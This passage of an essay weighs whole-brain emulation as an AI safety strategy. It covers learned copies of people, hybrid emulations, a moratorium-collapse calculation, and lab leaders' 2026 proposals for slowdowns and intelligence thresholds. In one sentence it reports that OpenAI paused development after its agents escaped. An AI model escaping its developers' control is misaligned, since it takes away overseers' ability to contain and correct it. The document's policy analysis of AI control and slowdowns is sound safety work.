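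The best reply is the memo's estimate that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI and the funded research would be a small part of neuroscience. Critics can answer that neuroscience has contributed little because nobody has yet discovered the most useful rules. That is possible, but such discoveries would have to come soon to affect the first AGI. Otherwise both the safety benefits and the harm will be limited.

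Wiring maps seem less risky because they don't reveal the learning rules, but they wouldn't be enough to produce a useful emulation. An emulation that couldn't learn might be accurate for a minute, and today's language models are probably already about as useful as a person with one minute of memory. The case for partial brain research therefore has to rest on experiments meant to make ordinary AI safer. These experiments are worth trying, but there is little evidence so far that they work.

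### Learned copies and partly learned emulations

Learned copies of people are already available, so they avoid the timing problem. A company could train a language model on a trusted researcher's interviews and writing, then run thousands of copies for much less than the cost of one emulation. But the copies would still be language models whose motives came from training, and a model can answer like someone without sharing that person's motives. The company would have to test them as it would any other AI, so it would lose the main advantage of starting from a human brain.

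This rules them out as a substitute for emulations in the first three plans. As a reference for values, they could help developers predict common opinions or find questions people are likely to disagree about. But they predict an individual's answers too poorly to replace asking the person, especially about new situations. They could support partial brain research by suggesting experiments for researchers to run on people.

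Some researchers hope to combine the two approaches. A project proposed at the Foresight workshop would record a mouse's entire life on video and audio, then train a network to behave like that mouse. The researchers would compare the network's reactions with the mouse's on new tasks, and later compare the network with a scan of the mouse's wiring. They estimated that the project would cost around $10 million. The network could pass the behavioural tests without having the same internal dynamics as the mouse, which matters most for a safety plan in situations the tests didn't cover.

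The same problem affects hybrid models of the brain. Adding training to a wiring map produced some of the most promising results in flies and simulated fish. But when researchers train a network to fill in missing learning rules, they may find rules that work well but differ from the ones human brains use. The emulation might closely match a person for 30 seconds and then gradually diverge as it learned. Training is probably necessary to make emulation practical, but every part that researchers fit to performance instead of measuring in a brain weakens the argument that copying a brain also copies human values.

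### How long a halt would have to last

The plans that need a working emulation depend on how long AI developers could be persuaded or forced to wait. The memo works through an example in which AI is already good enough to build an emulation in T months, while a moratorium stops anyone from making more powerful AI. Suppose the moratorium has a constant risk h of collapsing each month. If earlier research makes the emulation ready Δ months sooner, the chance of finishing before the collapse rises by

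e^(−h(T − Δ)) − e^(−hT) ≈ hΔe^(−hT).

This gain is small if the moratorium is very stable, because the emulation would be ready in time anyway. It is also small if the moratorium is likely to collapse almost at once. The gain is largest when h = 1/T. With T at 12 months and Δ at 0.3, it is then about

0.3 / (2.718 × 12) = 0.9%.

At that point, the chance of success rises from about 37% to 38%.

The memo assumes that $100 million spent before AGI would save those 0.3 months, since a capable AI would repeat or replace most of the earlier work. It guesses that there is a 1% chance of a future in which emulations are useful and governments agree to a moratorium, and that having emulations in time would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Using 0.3% as a more typical gain in the chance of finishing, the whole benefit is

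0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000003,

or three chances in a million.

All these inputs are guesses. The memo's author developed the ideas and edited the main text, but Claude mostly wrote the appendices, including the detailed estimate of running costs. The conclusion is also sensitive to the time saved. If earlier research saved 6 months instead of 0.3, with h still 1/12, the chance of finishing in time would rise from 37% to 61%.

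Funding emulation would be more valuable if a halt began before AGI. If the agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, as in the earlier example, cutting the wait for emulation from 22 years to 17 would raise the chance of finishing before it collapsed from 32% to 42%. This is the strongest argument for funding emulation now, but it applies only if governments agree to a halt soon and keep it for nearly two decades.

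Some people inside AI companies want to slow down, but none of the steps they have taken or proposed would commit companies to waiting until emulation is ready. In July 2026, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked Washington for help with a slowdown plan (Nolan, 2026). Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its development after its agents escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. According to The Decoder, he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an international organisation that could slow development when necessary.

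In late November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed more specific limits in OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI labs to agree on these limits. But the post also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

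At best, these limits could create the conditions in the memo's example, with companies allowed AI good enough to do neuroscience but not AI far beyond human ability. If a threshold held for a year or more, researchers could use that time to build an emulation. But a company that demonstrated adequate safeguards sooner could move past the threshold without waiting for an emulation. The limits also wouldn't fund brain scans or settle how companies should treat emulated people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the post, Downes (2026) argues that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That overstates the problem if companies actually have to prove their safeguards before continuing, but the effect depends on who sets the thresholds and who can enforce them.

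The proposal mentions perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a way to track progress. Perplexity would be a poor test of whether an emulation was too powerful, since a person can be a brilliant scientist without being good at guessing the next word in a document.

Other researchers have proposed a stricter agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit how much computing anyone can use to train AI and would track the chips. By the memo's central estimate, an emulation performs about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 2 × 10²⁵ a year, roughly as many as it took to train GPT-4. An agreement that permitted emulation would therefore have to allow some very large computing clusters and have inspectors check that they were running emulations rather than forbidden AI.
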